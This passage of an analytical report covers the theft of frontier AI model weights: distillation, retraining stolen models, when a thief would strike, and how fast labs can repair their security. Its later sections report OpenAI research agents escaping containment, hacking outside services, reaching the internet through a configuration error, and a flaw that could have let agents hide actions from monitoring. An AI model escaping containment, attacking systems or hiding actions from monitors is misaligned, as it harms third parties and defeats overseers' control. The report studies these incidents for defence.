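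Published experiments show that the gain can be large or almost nothing. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared two ways of improving a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. With reinforcement learning, in which the model practised mathematics and programming by trial and error, it reached 47% on an American school mathematics competition. With distillation, in which it learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, including full reasoning, it reached about 73%. However, the smaller model had a lot to learn from R1 because it was far weaker.

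*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found much less benefit. The researchers trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, which came without hidden reasoning. Paid raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and had closed little or none of the gap on tasks the training data hardly covered.

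A leading Chinese developer's best models are only months behind, so it has less to learn from a teacher model, but it can extract at least some of the teacher's reasoning. Lambert estimated that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. His own team used 20 billion tokens for a similar purpose in its open model, Olmo 3, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. But he doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in Chinese models' abilities, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

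His main reason is that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, where the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and generating the attempts takes most of the computing power. On his account, distillation is most useful at the start, when a developer enters a field where it has little data, and a lot of work remains afterwards. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open-model developers have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better.

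Zhipu's attempt to distil hacking skills gives a rough idea of how much distillation helps. According to Anthropic, Zhipu targeted the hacking abilities of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. It gave up on Fable 5 because of the model's safeguards and turned to models it thought less well guarded. In October, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Distillation was not enough to close the gap, but it may have narrowed it. Nobody knows how far behind GLM-5.3 would have been otherwise.

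In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the law professor Bahrad Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek had made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet was among China's strongest developers. Anthropic's September report weakened this argument, since it counted over 12 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks. The report also contradicted his statement that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full reasoning. It still makes sense for CAISI to measure, as he proposes, how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities and whether free models already offer the same help.

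White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that foreign developers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models by training on their outputs, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A thief with the weights could do better, because it would have the model's output probabilities, its reasoning and as many answers as the thief's chips could produce. But the thief would still have to do most of the reinforcement learning itself.

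### Training a stolen model further

A thief can skip the most expensive part of the work by continuing to train the stolen model on new data instead of using it to train a student. The nearest historical example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which RAND counts as one of two known losses of weights.

Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Stanford researchers soon trained the smallest version on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA and cost under $600 to make. Another academic team spent around $300 training a larger version, which they called Vicuna, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Academics could get the weights from Meta anyway, but the leak let anyone with a suitable computer do the same kind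 of work.

These models were cheap because Meta had already paid for the difficult part, pretraining. Further training drew out abilities that LLaMA mostly already had, and the resulting models were still much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. The leaked weights also gave only a brief advantage, because in July Meta published the stronger Llama 2 under terms that let most companies use it commercially.

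RAND's other case, the Mistral leak, is a better guide to what professionals can do. Mistral's chief executive said the company had made the leaked model by retraining Llama 2 so it could start working quickly with a few customers. This saved a good team time while it developed its own weights. A state that stole a frontier model could do the same from a much better starting point.

The thief would still lack the data that trained the model and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, since the weights don't include them. Lambert says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of distillation today, especially if the prompts need carefully designed environments, the simulated settings in which a model tries a task and gets a score. The thief might also have only the finished model, which can be harder to adapt than a version from before the last stages of training. At some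 point the thief would also want a larger model or a different design, which usually means starting again.

Stolen research methods would help a thief with all of this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), warns that stealing them could save an adversary years of work. It also notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, so the two kinds of theft overlap a little.

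Stealing a lab's methods can save a thief more over time than stealing its weights. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, the usual estimate, and the thief's methods are a year behind. If the leader spends $1 billion on a training run, the thief would need about $3 billion to train an equal model. Stealing the weights saves the thief that $3 billion once. Stealing the methods saves it about $2 billion on each run of this size, including this one, provided its own researchers then keep up with the leader's. After two runs, that comes to about $4 billion, more than the weights saved.

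The weights are therefore worth most to a thief that has good researchers, plenty of data and its own training systems but lacks the computing power for a frontier training run. The leading Chinese developers fit this description fairly well. They have fewer chips than their American competitors but, in Lambert's view, excellent reinforcement learning systems.

### Using a stolen model to do research

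The last way to benefit is to have the stolen model do some of the thief's research. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario for which Dean wrote his security forecast, describes a fictional American company whose model, Agent-1, helps it make progress about 50% faster. The scenario estimates that stealing Agent-1 could also speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%.

In the scenario, a company with Agent-1 improves its methods as much in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. But better methods account for only about half of all AI progress there. The other half comes from using more computing power, which a stolen model doesn't supply. If that half continued at its old pace, total progress would be about 25% faster (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25).

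Evidence from late 2026 suggests the figure was reasonable for a model of that kind. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what, so the share is uncertain. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development.

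If Claude did 26% of the work and took up no human time, and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic's researchers would get through about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude would have to do a third of the work to reach the multiplier of 1.5 in *AI 2027*, and half to double the pace. The true speed-up could be lower, because people have to check Claude's work and wait for experiments to run, or higher, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

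By this calculation, present models are probably still below the research automation threshold. At Clymer and colleagues' lower threshold, a lab's AI agents matter more to it than half its research staff. If labour were all that counted, the agents would have to do about half the work to reach it. Claude's share is roughly a quarter, but it rose by 25 percentage points in six months, and another rise of that size would take it to about half by February 2027. The rise could slow, since the remaining work may be harder to hand over to AI. Even so, it would be rash to assume the threshold is several years away.

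Passing the lower threshold might not start a runaway acceleration. Suppose each generation makes research *r* times as fast, but the generation after it takes *d* times as much research to build. Each generation then takes *d*/*r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2 and *d* is 1.3, every generation takes about 8% longer than the last, even with more help from AI. If *r* is 1.5 instead, every generation takes about 13% less time, and progress keeps accelerating. A stolen model would be far more valuable in the second case, because the thief could start the same process.

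Chinese companies already have some of this help. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its systems for building models, create tasks for reinforcement learning, and study new model designs. Zhipu used it to filter training data and judge other models' answers. SenseTime had it write distillation software and start and monitor training runs. These developers' own models are only months behind Claude and can do similar work.

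A thief who can already use American companies' models would gain less than the full speed-up from stolen weights. If the stolen model made research 1.5 times as fast, but the models the thief could already use made it 1.3 times as fast, the theft would add only about 15% (1.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.15). It would add more if American companies got better at stopping the thief from using their models, so stricter controls on customers would also make the weights more worth stealing.

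Running a stolen model would also take chips from the thief's other work, which matters in China because it has far fewer chips than the United States. Renting Claude uses American chips, so a Chinese company might prefer to keep renting it for ordinary research and save the stolen model for the work it most wanted to hide.

### A thief six months behind

Suppose the thief's own research is six months behind the victim's, and both have been moving at the same speed. The thief steals a model that lets it work 1.5 times as fast, and the victim, which has the same model, gets the same speed-up. Counting progress in months at the old speed, each makes 18 months of progress in the next year, so the victim is still six months ahead.

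The table compares this with other cases. For simplicity, the speed-up applies to all progress, and the thief gets no help from AI unless it steals the model.

| | Victim's progress in a year | Thief's progress in a year | Victim's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a speed-up | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Only the victim works 1.5 times as fast (no theft) | 18 months | 12 months | 12 months |
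| Both work 1.5 times as fast (theft) | 18 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Victim's next model doubles its speed after six months (theft) | 21 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| The same, without a theft | 21 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Only the thief works 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | 18 months | none |

In this example, the theft stops the thief from falling further behind but doesn't let it catch up. The thief would catch up within a year only if the victim got no benefit from its own model, which is implausible. If the victim then builds a better model and the thief doesn't, the victim's lead grows again but stays six months smaller than it would have been without the theft.

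The thief would also need only four months, instead of six, to build a model as good as the stolen one. That shortens the head start, but only because the thief now works faster. It can start on its next model two months earlier, and the time saved keeps growing for as long as the speed-up lasts.

A smaller speed-up makes all these effects smaller. If the thief could already work 1.2 times as fast with rented or home-made models, then without the theft it would make 14.4 months of progress in the year, and the victim's lead would grow to 9.6 months instead of 12. The theft would then save the thief 3.6 months instead of six. If only half of all progress came from research methods, the theft would save even less.

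The example also leaves out the other uses of the weights. The thief might train the stolen model further and soon have a model close to the victim's best, even though its own research was still six months behind. The lead in the table measures what each side can build for itself, and that ability matters more the longer the competition goes on.

### Whether stealing weakens a thief's own research

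Some people argue that theft harms the thief in the long run, because a country that can steal technology has less reason to develop its own. East Germany is the best-studied case. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) matches the information East German informants sent home from 1970 to 1989 with the productivity gap between East and West German industries.

However, their main finding is that the gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. They estimate that by the end of the Cold War it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, on average, if East Germany had not spied. Stolen designs may still have displaced some of the country's own research, but on this estimate its industries were better off with them. East Germany remained far behind, but it also had a planned economy and limited access to Western technology, so its overall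 failure is weak evidence about the effects of espionage.

Most of East Germany's benefit from stolen information came from a few high-quality pieces, and it was greatest in industries already close to the West German level. Frontier weights are also high-quality information, and the leading Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than most East German industries ever were. The comparison is imperfect, because East German firms had to learn from stolen documents before they could use them, whereas a developer could use a stolen model immediately and rely on it without learning much.

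A student model can overtake its teacher, so distillation need not make a developer dependent on a better teacher for each new generation. Lambert cites a version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, that became the company's best. He thinks much of its strength came from distilling the larger Opus. The Chinese companies accused of the largest distillation campaigns have also kept building their own reinforcement learning systems, which they probably would not have done if buying answers had replaced their research.

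## When a thief who may succeed only once would strike

A model that triples the pace of research is worth far more to a thief than one that speeds it up by 50%. A thief who expects to succeed only once therefore has a reason to wait for a better model. This is a problem for the second-chance argument, which depends on the first stolen model being an early and fairly harmless one. If the thief waits, the lab may not improve its security until after it has lost a much more dangerous model.

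Banerjee thinks the most valuable target is a model that a lab uses internally but hasn't released, provided it greatly speeds up research. His example is an imaginary GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast and would do the same for a thief. He is less sure that a model without this effect is worth stealing.

### Agent-1 or Agent-2

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese planners who face this choice in mid-2026. The leading Chinese company is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. Chinese spies regularly steal research methods from OpenBrain, but copying its weights would be a much bigger operation. The planners think they could do it, but "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They can take Agent-1 now, which makes research about 50% faster, or wait for a better model and risk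 losing their chance.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits before stealing OpenBrain's model weights. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research. The company keeps the model to itself, but Chinese spies inside the company know about it. In February the American government asks for stronger security, but China steals the weights before the changes can help. OpenBrain detects the theft. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to prevent another, and the president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent.

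Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. The scenario says it waited too long and hadn't spent enough on infiltrating the right places. The second reason probably mattered more, because waiting makes sense only for a thief who already has a way in and can keep it. China could wait because its spies had been inside OpenBrain for years.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but the episode is fiction. It plausibly describes how a patient thief might reason, but it is weak evidence about what a real intelligence agency would do.

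### The value of access that a theft may use up

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses when to use a secret way into a target's computers, such as an unreported software flaw or a disloyal employee. It compares this to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. Saving the agent for an important event may be worthwhile, but the enemy may discover the agent first.

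Their model has five quantities:

- *G* is the gain from using the access now.
- *V* is the value of still having the access in the next period.
- *P* is the chance that the access survives until then if the thief doesn't use it.
- *S* is the chance that it survives if the thief does use it.
- *w* is the discount factor, typically about 0.9 a year, which means that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

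Using the access now is worth *G* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the thief should strike now if

*G* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

*P* − *S* is the extra risk of losing access that the theft itself causes. If the theft doesn't add to the risk of losing access, the thief has no reason to wait.

In the paper's simplest example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. If *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.1, the best policy is to strike on a 3 or higher. Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes that double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32). With the same values of *P* and *S*, the best policy under their formula is to strike only at 16 or 32, so the thief should act in a third of years instead of two-thirds. Waiting is more valuable when a few opportunities are worth far more than the rest.

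A criminal who sells stolen credit card details can expect much the same reward every year, so the best policy is to use the access immediately and for as long as it lasts. A gang that wanted to ransom or quickly sell any frontier model would be in a similar position, but a state that wants to automate AI research has more reason to wait.

### Choosing between two generations

Unlike die rolls, the stakes for a model thief tend to rise with each generation. Suppose today's model is worth 1 to the thief and the next will be worth 5. After a theft, the thief has only a 10% chance of still having access when the next model is ready (*S* = 0.1). Without discounting, stealing now is worth 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.5, and waiting is worth 5*P*, so the thief should wait if *P* is above 0.3. A discount factor of 0.9 raises this threshold only to about 0.32.

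The planners in *AI 2027* face similar odds. Suppose a stolen model helps them for six months, until they could have built an equal one themselves. In that time, Agent-1 would give them 3 extra months of research progress (6 × 0.5) and Agent-2 would give them 12 (6 × 2), four times as much. If they can succeed only once, *S* is zero, and waiting pays if they have more than a 25% chance of keeping their access, so it can be the right choice even if they think they will probably lose it.

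This also means that waiting often fails. If a thief has a 50% chance of keeping access through each generation, and each model is worth five times the last, the thief should keep waiting. But the chance of still having access after three generations is only 12.5% (0.5³). So Russia's failure in the scenario doesn't prove that waiting was a mistake, although a thief who never stops waiting gets nothing.

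The answer changes if thefts often go unnoticed, because that raises *S*. The table shows, without discounting, the minimum chance of keeping unused access that would make waiting worthwhile for a thief.

| Value of the next model compared with today's | If 10% of access survives a theft | If 30% survives | If 60% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60% | 80% | never worth waiting |
| 5 times | 30% | 50% | 80% |
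| 10 times | 20% | 40% | 70% |

A thief who is confident they won't be noticed should usually take today's model and come back for the next. The lab then gets no second chance either. Uncertainty about progress also favours stealing early. If the next model is equally likely to be worth 5 or 1, its average value is 3, and the thief needs a 43% chance of keeping access to justify waiting, instead of 30%.

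Fear of a security upgrade lowers *P* and has the same effect. Suppose the thief has an 80% chance of keeping unused access and a 10% chance of keeping it after a theft. Waiting is worth 4, so the thief waits. If the lab plans an upgrade that cuts both chances to a quarter of those values, waiting is worth only 1, while stealing now is worth about 1.1. The planned upgrade may provoke an immediate theft, but the lab is still much better off because the thief can expect to gain about 1.1 instead of 4.

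AI may also make some kinds of access harder to save for later. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on two web browsers in which other people independently found only about 3% to 5% of flaws over three years, so a hacker could expect a secret flaw to stay useful for a long time. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that if people searched harder for flaws, each flaw would be less likely to last, and those who held one would have more reason to use it soon. Models that search software for flaws should have this effect, though they won't expose a disloyal employee.

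The second-chance argument relies on the lab responding strongly to a theft, but a strong response makes *S* low, which in these examples encourages the thief to wait for a more dangerous model. A lab facing a patient thief also has no repeated attacks to learn from, unlike the firm in Böhme and Moore's model.

### What China has done in similar situations

Governments don't always wait for the best moment to strike. Axelrod and Iliev ask why the Chinese army was using its methods for routine industrial espionage, which vigilant targets often discovered, when it could have saved them for a crisis. China may have expected the methods to stop working soon anyway. It may also have expected many victims not to notice, since some had taken years to do so. Both reasons could also apply to a thief targeting an AI lab.

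They think China did act too early in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare earths during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Rare earths are used in electronics and cars, and China supplied 97% of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China lost a threat it could probably have kept for years. By their analysis, China should have waited for a more important dispute.

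These cases are a reason to doubt that China would wait for the ideal model. But a trade threat differs from a spying operation, and the examples overrepresent impatience, since the public record wouldn't include a secret method that a state is still saving.

### Whether a second theft would be worth it

In *AI 2027*, China steals only one model, Agent-2, but a contributor to the scenario later wrote online that this was a toss-up. It seemed very plausible to the contributor that China would also steal one of Agent-2's successors, Agent-3 or Agent-4. The contributor's reasons against a second theft were that the company and the government could quickly make it harder and slower, and that China would be only two or three months behind through 2027, so it would gain too little to justify stealing again.

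The second reason applies to some first thefts too. A rival that can soon build an equal model gains little from stealing one, especially if the theft risks retaliation. It might never steal anything, or might save its access for a model it couldn't match.

China has more to gain from a theft than the contributor's figure of two to three months implies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, which is close to the lag in the scenario before the theft of Agent-2. The contributor's figure describes China after it has already stolen a model, so it is a better argument against a second theft than against a first.

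Even then, a lag of two months can be large if AI is doing the research. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's methods improve 10 times as fast as they would without AI, and in August 25 times as fast. At those speeds, two months of work equals 20 to 50 months at the pace without AI. In August, the doves among Chinese officials propose stealing weights again, while the hawks want action against Taiwan.

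A researcher who commented on a draft of the scenario thought a second theft was likely, partly because newer models might be smaller and easier to copy. But the researcher also pointed out that when AI progress is very fast, a thief has time for only a few operations that each take months. The contributor's argument is therefore strongest while progress is fairly slow. Near the research automation threshold, a thief could gain much more from another theft but might not have time to prepare it.

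### What the small number of known thefts can show

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. Thieves may be waiting for a better model, but they may also have tried and failed, or may not have wanted the weights enough to try. Some may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

The record does count against frequent thefts that labs notice and disclose. Suppose spies had a 50% chance of stealing each of ten leading models, and the public had a 50% chance of learning about each theft. The chance of hearing about none would be only about 6% (0.75¹⁰). But if the public learned of only one theft in ten, that chance would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰), and hearing about none would be very weak evidence against frequent theft.

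There is weak evidence that labs don't catch every spy. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio using a device hidden in a conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* quotes Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, as saying that one arrest means "half a dozen" other spies haven't been caught. Watt's estimate is a rule of thumb. The employee isn't charged with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, and his lawyer says the allegations are out of character.

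Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big labs, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. If he is right, the spies may have stolen weights without being detected, but they may also have access to the weights and be waiting to use it. Or they may be unable to reach the weights, or be there for the research methods instead.

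China is clearly interested in American AI. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* calls chips and AI the "holy grail" of Chinese espionage. It cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that about 600,000 people work for the Chinese state on intelligence and security. But China might want chips and research methods more than the weights of any current model. Distillation also gives Chinese companies a cheaper way to learn from American models.

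Records of failed attempts would help distinguish these explanations. Many serious attempts to copy weights would be evidence that thieves are neither waiting nor indifferent. If a lab found an intruder who could have copied the weights for months but hadn't, it would be more likely that thieves are waiting. If the companies answer Congressman Khanna's request for data on every known attempt, their answers could reveal more than a count of successful thefts would.

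Until such evidence appears, a lab can't infer from the lack of known thefts that its next model will be safe. Thieves who were waiting for a good enough model may strike, and those who had no interest in earlier models may want this one. A thief who succeeded without being noticed can probably do it again. A lab has the most reason for confidence if serious attempts have already failed, but even then an attacker may spend more to steal a more valuable model. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may already have a way in and be saving it.

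## Whether labs can improve their security between generations

A lab whose model is stolen gets a second chance only if it notices the theft, finds out how the thief got in, finishes the repair before its next important model exists, and keeps the new protection even when it slows research. If the lab fails at any of these, it may well lose the next model too.

Labs can easily overlook the need to find out how a theft happened. Suppose an intelligence agency tells a lab that a foreign government is running its model, but nobody can tell whether the thief used a software flaw or an employee. The lab could spend months rebuilding its network while an employee copies the next model. Improving all of its security at once would avoid this mistake, but it takes longer.

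### A year of repairs against several new models

Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* gives the most detailed estimate of how long it takes to improve security. He counts a lab as having reached a security level when the attackers that level is meant to stop would have only a 5% chance of stealing its weights within two months. In the scenario, China steals the model Agent-2 from the fictional company OpenBrain in early 2027, and Dean expects the American government to find out within a month and help the company. He estimates that getting from SL3 to SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, takes about 12 months even as a top government priority.

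The table sets his forecast for OpenBrain's security beside the speed of its research, compared with research without AI.

| Date | Security of weights | Security of research methods | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | SL3 | SL2 | 2 times |
| April 2027 | SL3 | SL3 | 5 times |
| August 2027 | SL4 | SL3 | 25 times |
| December 2027 | SL5 | SL5 | 1,000 times |

The security of OpenBrain's weights rises by two levels between April and December, while its research becomes 200 times faster. For most of 2027, the company therefore cannot stop a determined state from stealing models that could transform the thief's research. On these figures, OpenBrain reaches SL5 only after the most important models exist.

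The number of models a lab has to protect before it finishes its repairs depends on how quickly it notices the theft and how often new generations appear. In the table below, the first new generation arrives one full interval after the theft. The second row uses the 14 months that the SolarWinds hackers had undetected access, and the last two rows are hypothetical.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to repair | New generations if one appears every 4 months | New generations if one appears every year |
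|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 1 month | 12 months | 3 | 1 |
| Noticed as slowly as SolarWinds | 14 months | 12 months | 6 | 2 |
| Repair in half the time | 1 month | 6 months | 1 | none |
| Most of the work done before the theft | 1 month | 3 months | 1 | none |

Competition between labs makes the problem worse. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead changed hands after a median of about seven weeks, which would mean about seven changes in Dean's 12 months. Many of these would be one company overtaking another, and the victim has to protect only its own models. But a state that wants the best available model can choose among several labs. If only the victim improves its security, the thief can try the next company to take the lead.

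### What the expert polls can support

Dean based several of his estimates on two polls of people attending AI security workshops. In the first, from November 2024, 27 people answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| No AI company will reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help | 63% | 19% | 19% |
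| If AI security were the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion to spend, SL5 would take less than six months | 22% | 22% | 56% |

In the second poll, from January 2025, ten people gave an average probability of 47% that the government would learn within a month if frontier weights were stolen in 2027. They gave a 33% chance that, once the government knew China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, it would urgently bring security up to SL5 within six months. Multiplying the two gives only about a 15% chance of both.

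Dean made some of these estimates more optimistic. He raised the 47% "slightly" and forecast that the government would find out in time, because he expected it to be watching AI companies closely by 2027. The group also gave a 41.5% chance that a data centre the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this too, and forecast that the leading American project would reach SL5 for its weights around the end of 2027.

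The polls can't show whether SL5 takes nine months or two years, because they are small and old, and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than most specialists do. They do suggest that people who had thought about the problem generally considered a quick fix unlikely, although six of the 27 thought six months would be enough if the work had unlimited priority.

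### Why strong protection takes so long

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that protecting weights from states requires new hardware and very different data centres, and that a lab has to build, test and improve these several times. Computers that run a model need the same protection as those that train it, because they also hold the weights. He quotes an unnamed security expert who thinks China could probably still steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority, even after a private company ran a crash security programme. The expert thinks that reducing the risk below 10% would take something close to a government project.

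Other AI safety researchers give more ordinary reasons for delay. Some of the equipment RAND recommends for SL5 doesn't exist yet. Labs also depend on a lot of outside software, some of it maintained by one person in their spare time. A lab could write its own replacements, but new tools used by a few hundred people tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular ones that millions have tested. The lab would also have to hire more engineers, any of whom might work for a spy agency.

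Even good security equipment fails if employees work around it. On the day a lab switches on a strict new system, researchers will ask for hundreds of exceptions so they can do their jobs, and the security staff may have to grant many of them. Habits also take longer to change at a company that has always let employees discuss their work freely.

Insiders remain a problem even after a lab cuts its staff. The ten people in the second poll gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government chose them carefully. If each person's risk is independent, halving the group would reduce the chance only to 30%.

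It isn't clear that a lab needs everything on RAND's list. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed widely, with some thinking its SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker and others thinking nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Aschenbrenner also sees reason for hope because China may not yet be making its greatest effort. If so, a lab only has to stay ahead of the attacks it actually faces. He thinks private companies could probably stop ordinary economic espionage, citing trading firms that protect secrets an employee could explain in an hour.

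Partial protection also reduces the number of possible thieves. A lab that can stop criminals but not the most capable states may still lose its model to a government, but that government has its own reasons to keep the model away from terrorists. This is much weaker protection than SL5, but a lab can probably reach it between two generations.

### What security costs research

The fourth condition, keeping the protection when it slows work down, is hard to meet because security affects almost everything a researcher does. Besides the limits on sharing information that Brundage describes, people wait for approval to run experiments or use new tools. They may also be unable to use the newest model for their work, which would slow them down more as models got better at research.

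Safety research may suffer even more than other research. Much of it consists of trying things on the most capable model available, such as testing whether a monitoring system can catch the model misbehaving. This requires many people to have broad access to the model, which a security team wants to prevent. A lab that locked down its models after a theft might therefore learn less about whether they were safe, even as it protected them from spies. The researchers who make this argument still think strong security is worth this drawback.

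A lab can reduce this disruption by deciding which work resumes first. OpenAI says that when it moved its research to more secure systems in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as people intend.

### Whether a quick partial repair would hold

*AI 2027* describes a simpler measure that a lab could use before it reaches SL5. After the theft, OpenBrain limits how much data can leave its data centres. The limit slows its research only a little, but copying its next model, Agent-3, in the same way would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies, now on high alert, are confident that they would notice preparations for a bigger operation.

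The researcher who thought a second theft was likely has become less confident in this measure, because a limit on data protects large files best and newer models may be smaller. Much of a model's value may also come from the later stages of training, and a thief might be able to copy those abilities in a more compact form. The researcher still thinks it plausible that China would succeed only once.

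Dean's figures support part of this objection. He expects OpenBrain's model files to halve in size between April and December 2027. If a limit made the larger file take three months to copy, a thief could copy the smaller one in six weeks unless the lab tightened the limit. The limit also works only if someone is watching, because it gives the lab more time to catch a thief but doesn't prevent theft. It is a reasonable first fix if the lab knows about the theft, but much less useful otherwise.

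### OpenAI's repairs in 2026

No lab appears to have lost a frontier model to spies and then publicly rebuilt its security. The closest evidence comes from incidents in which OpenAI's own AI agents escaped containment. These were not thefts of weights, but they show how quickly a leading lab can repair its defences when it has a strong reason to.

The models that hacked Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In an update that month, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. It also stopped its frontier models from running research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

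Lasting repairs took weeks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had started to separate research tasks more strictly from each other and from the internet, remove potentially vulnerable shared services, and reduce permanent access rights.

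OpenAI had also found that before July its monitoring hadn't covered every task in which a model used tools. The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and uses about 20% as much inference compute as the work it monitors. OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

On 20 September, about a month after this announcement, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after July had not been enough. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

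This time OpenAI cut its most capable models off from the internet completely during training. After July it had kept a few connections for measurements, logs and authentication. It then had AI agents attack these services, and the agents found flaws in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents escaped from isolated environments and moved between systems, but OpenAI said they found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

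One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but hadn't released a new version. Everyone who used the published version stayed exposed for months after the fix. A lab that depends on outside software may have to wait for its developers to release a repair.

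METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

In November, OpenAI described a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's ban on internet access doesn't cover every use. Once the company lets its staff use a new model, the model may reach the wider internet, the company's messages and its code, and OpenAI relies more on monitoring.

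### How far these incidents apply to theft

OpenAI's record on the four conditions is mixed. It was slow to notice the first problem, and it acknowledges in its technical report on the July attack that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It found specific causes and fixed many flaws within weeks, but a similar failure happened before it finished the work. It has kept at least one expensive protection, the ban on internet access during training, though only for about two months so far.

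Some of the repairs should also make weights harder to steal. An outside hacker has fewer ways into a training system with no internet connection, and an employee with fewer permanent access rights can copy less. But a monitor designed to detect bad behaviour by a model may not detect an employee copying a file. AI agents can test whether a network stops other agents from escaping, but they can't test whether someone would accept a bribe.

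A theft is also likely to be harder to notice than an escape. The agents attacked another company, which detected them, and OpenAI could examine records of what they had done. A spy might wait months, act once, and try to leave no records. Without much more government help, a lab therefore probably couldn't make repairs after a secret theft much faster than OpenAI did.

Protecting weights may be easier in one respect than containing models, because hardly anyone needs to move a complete copy of the weights. A lab could block almost all such transfers without stopping much research. OpenAI was trying to contain models that researchers wanted to give tools and code, and every useful connection was a possible way out.

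Anthropic revealed in its stock market filing that it had accepted a delay of more than a month specifically to protect weights, the clearest example of a lab doing so. This meets part of the fourth condition, since Anthropic gave up speed for security without a publicly known theft forcing it to. The filing shows the delay, but outsiders can't tell how much safer the weights became.

### What labs now promise

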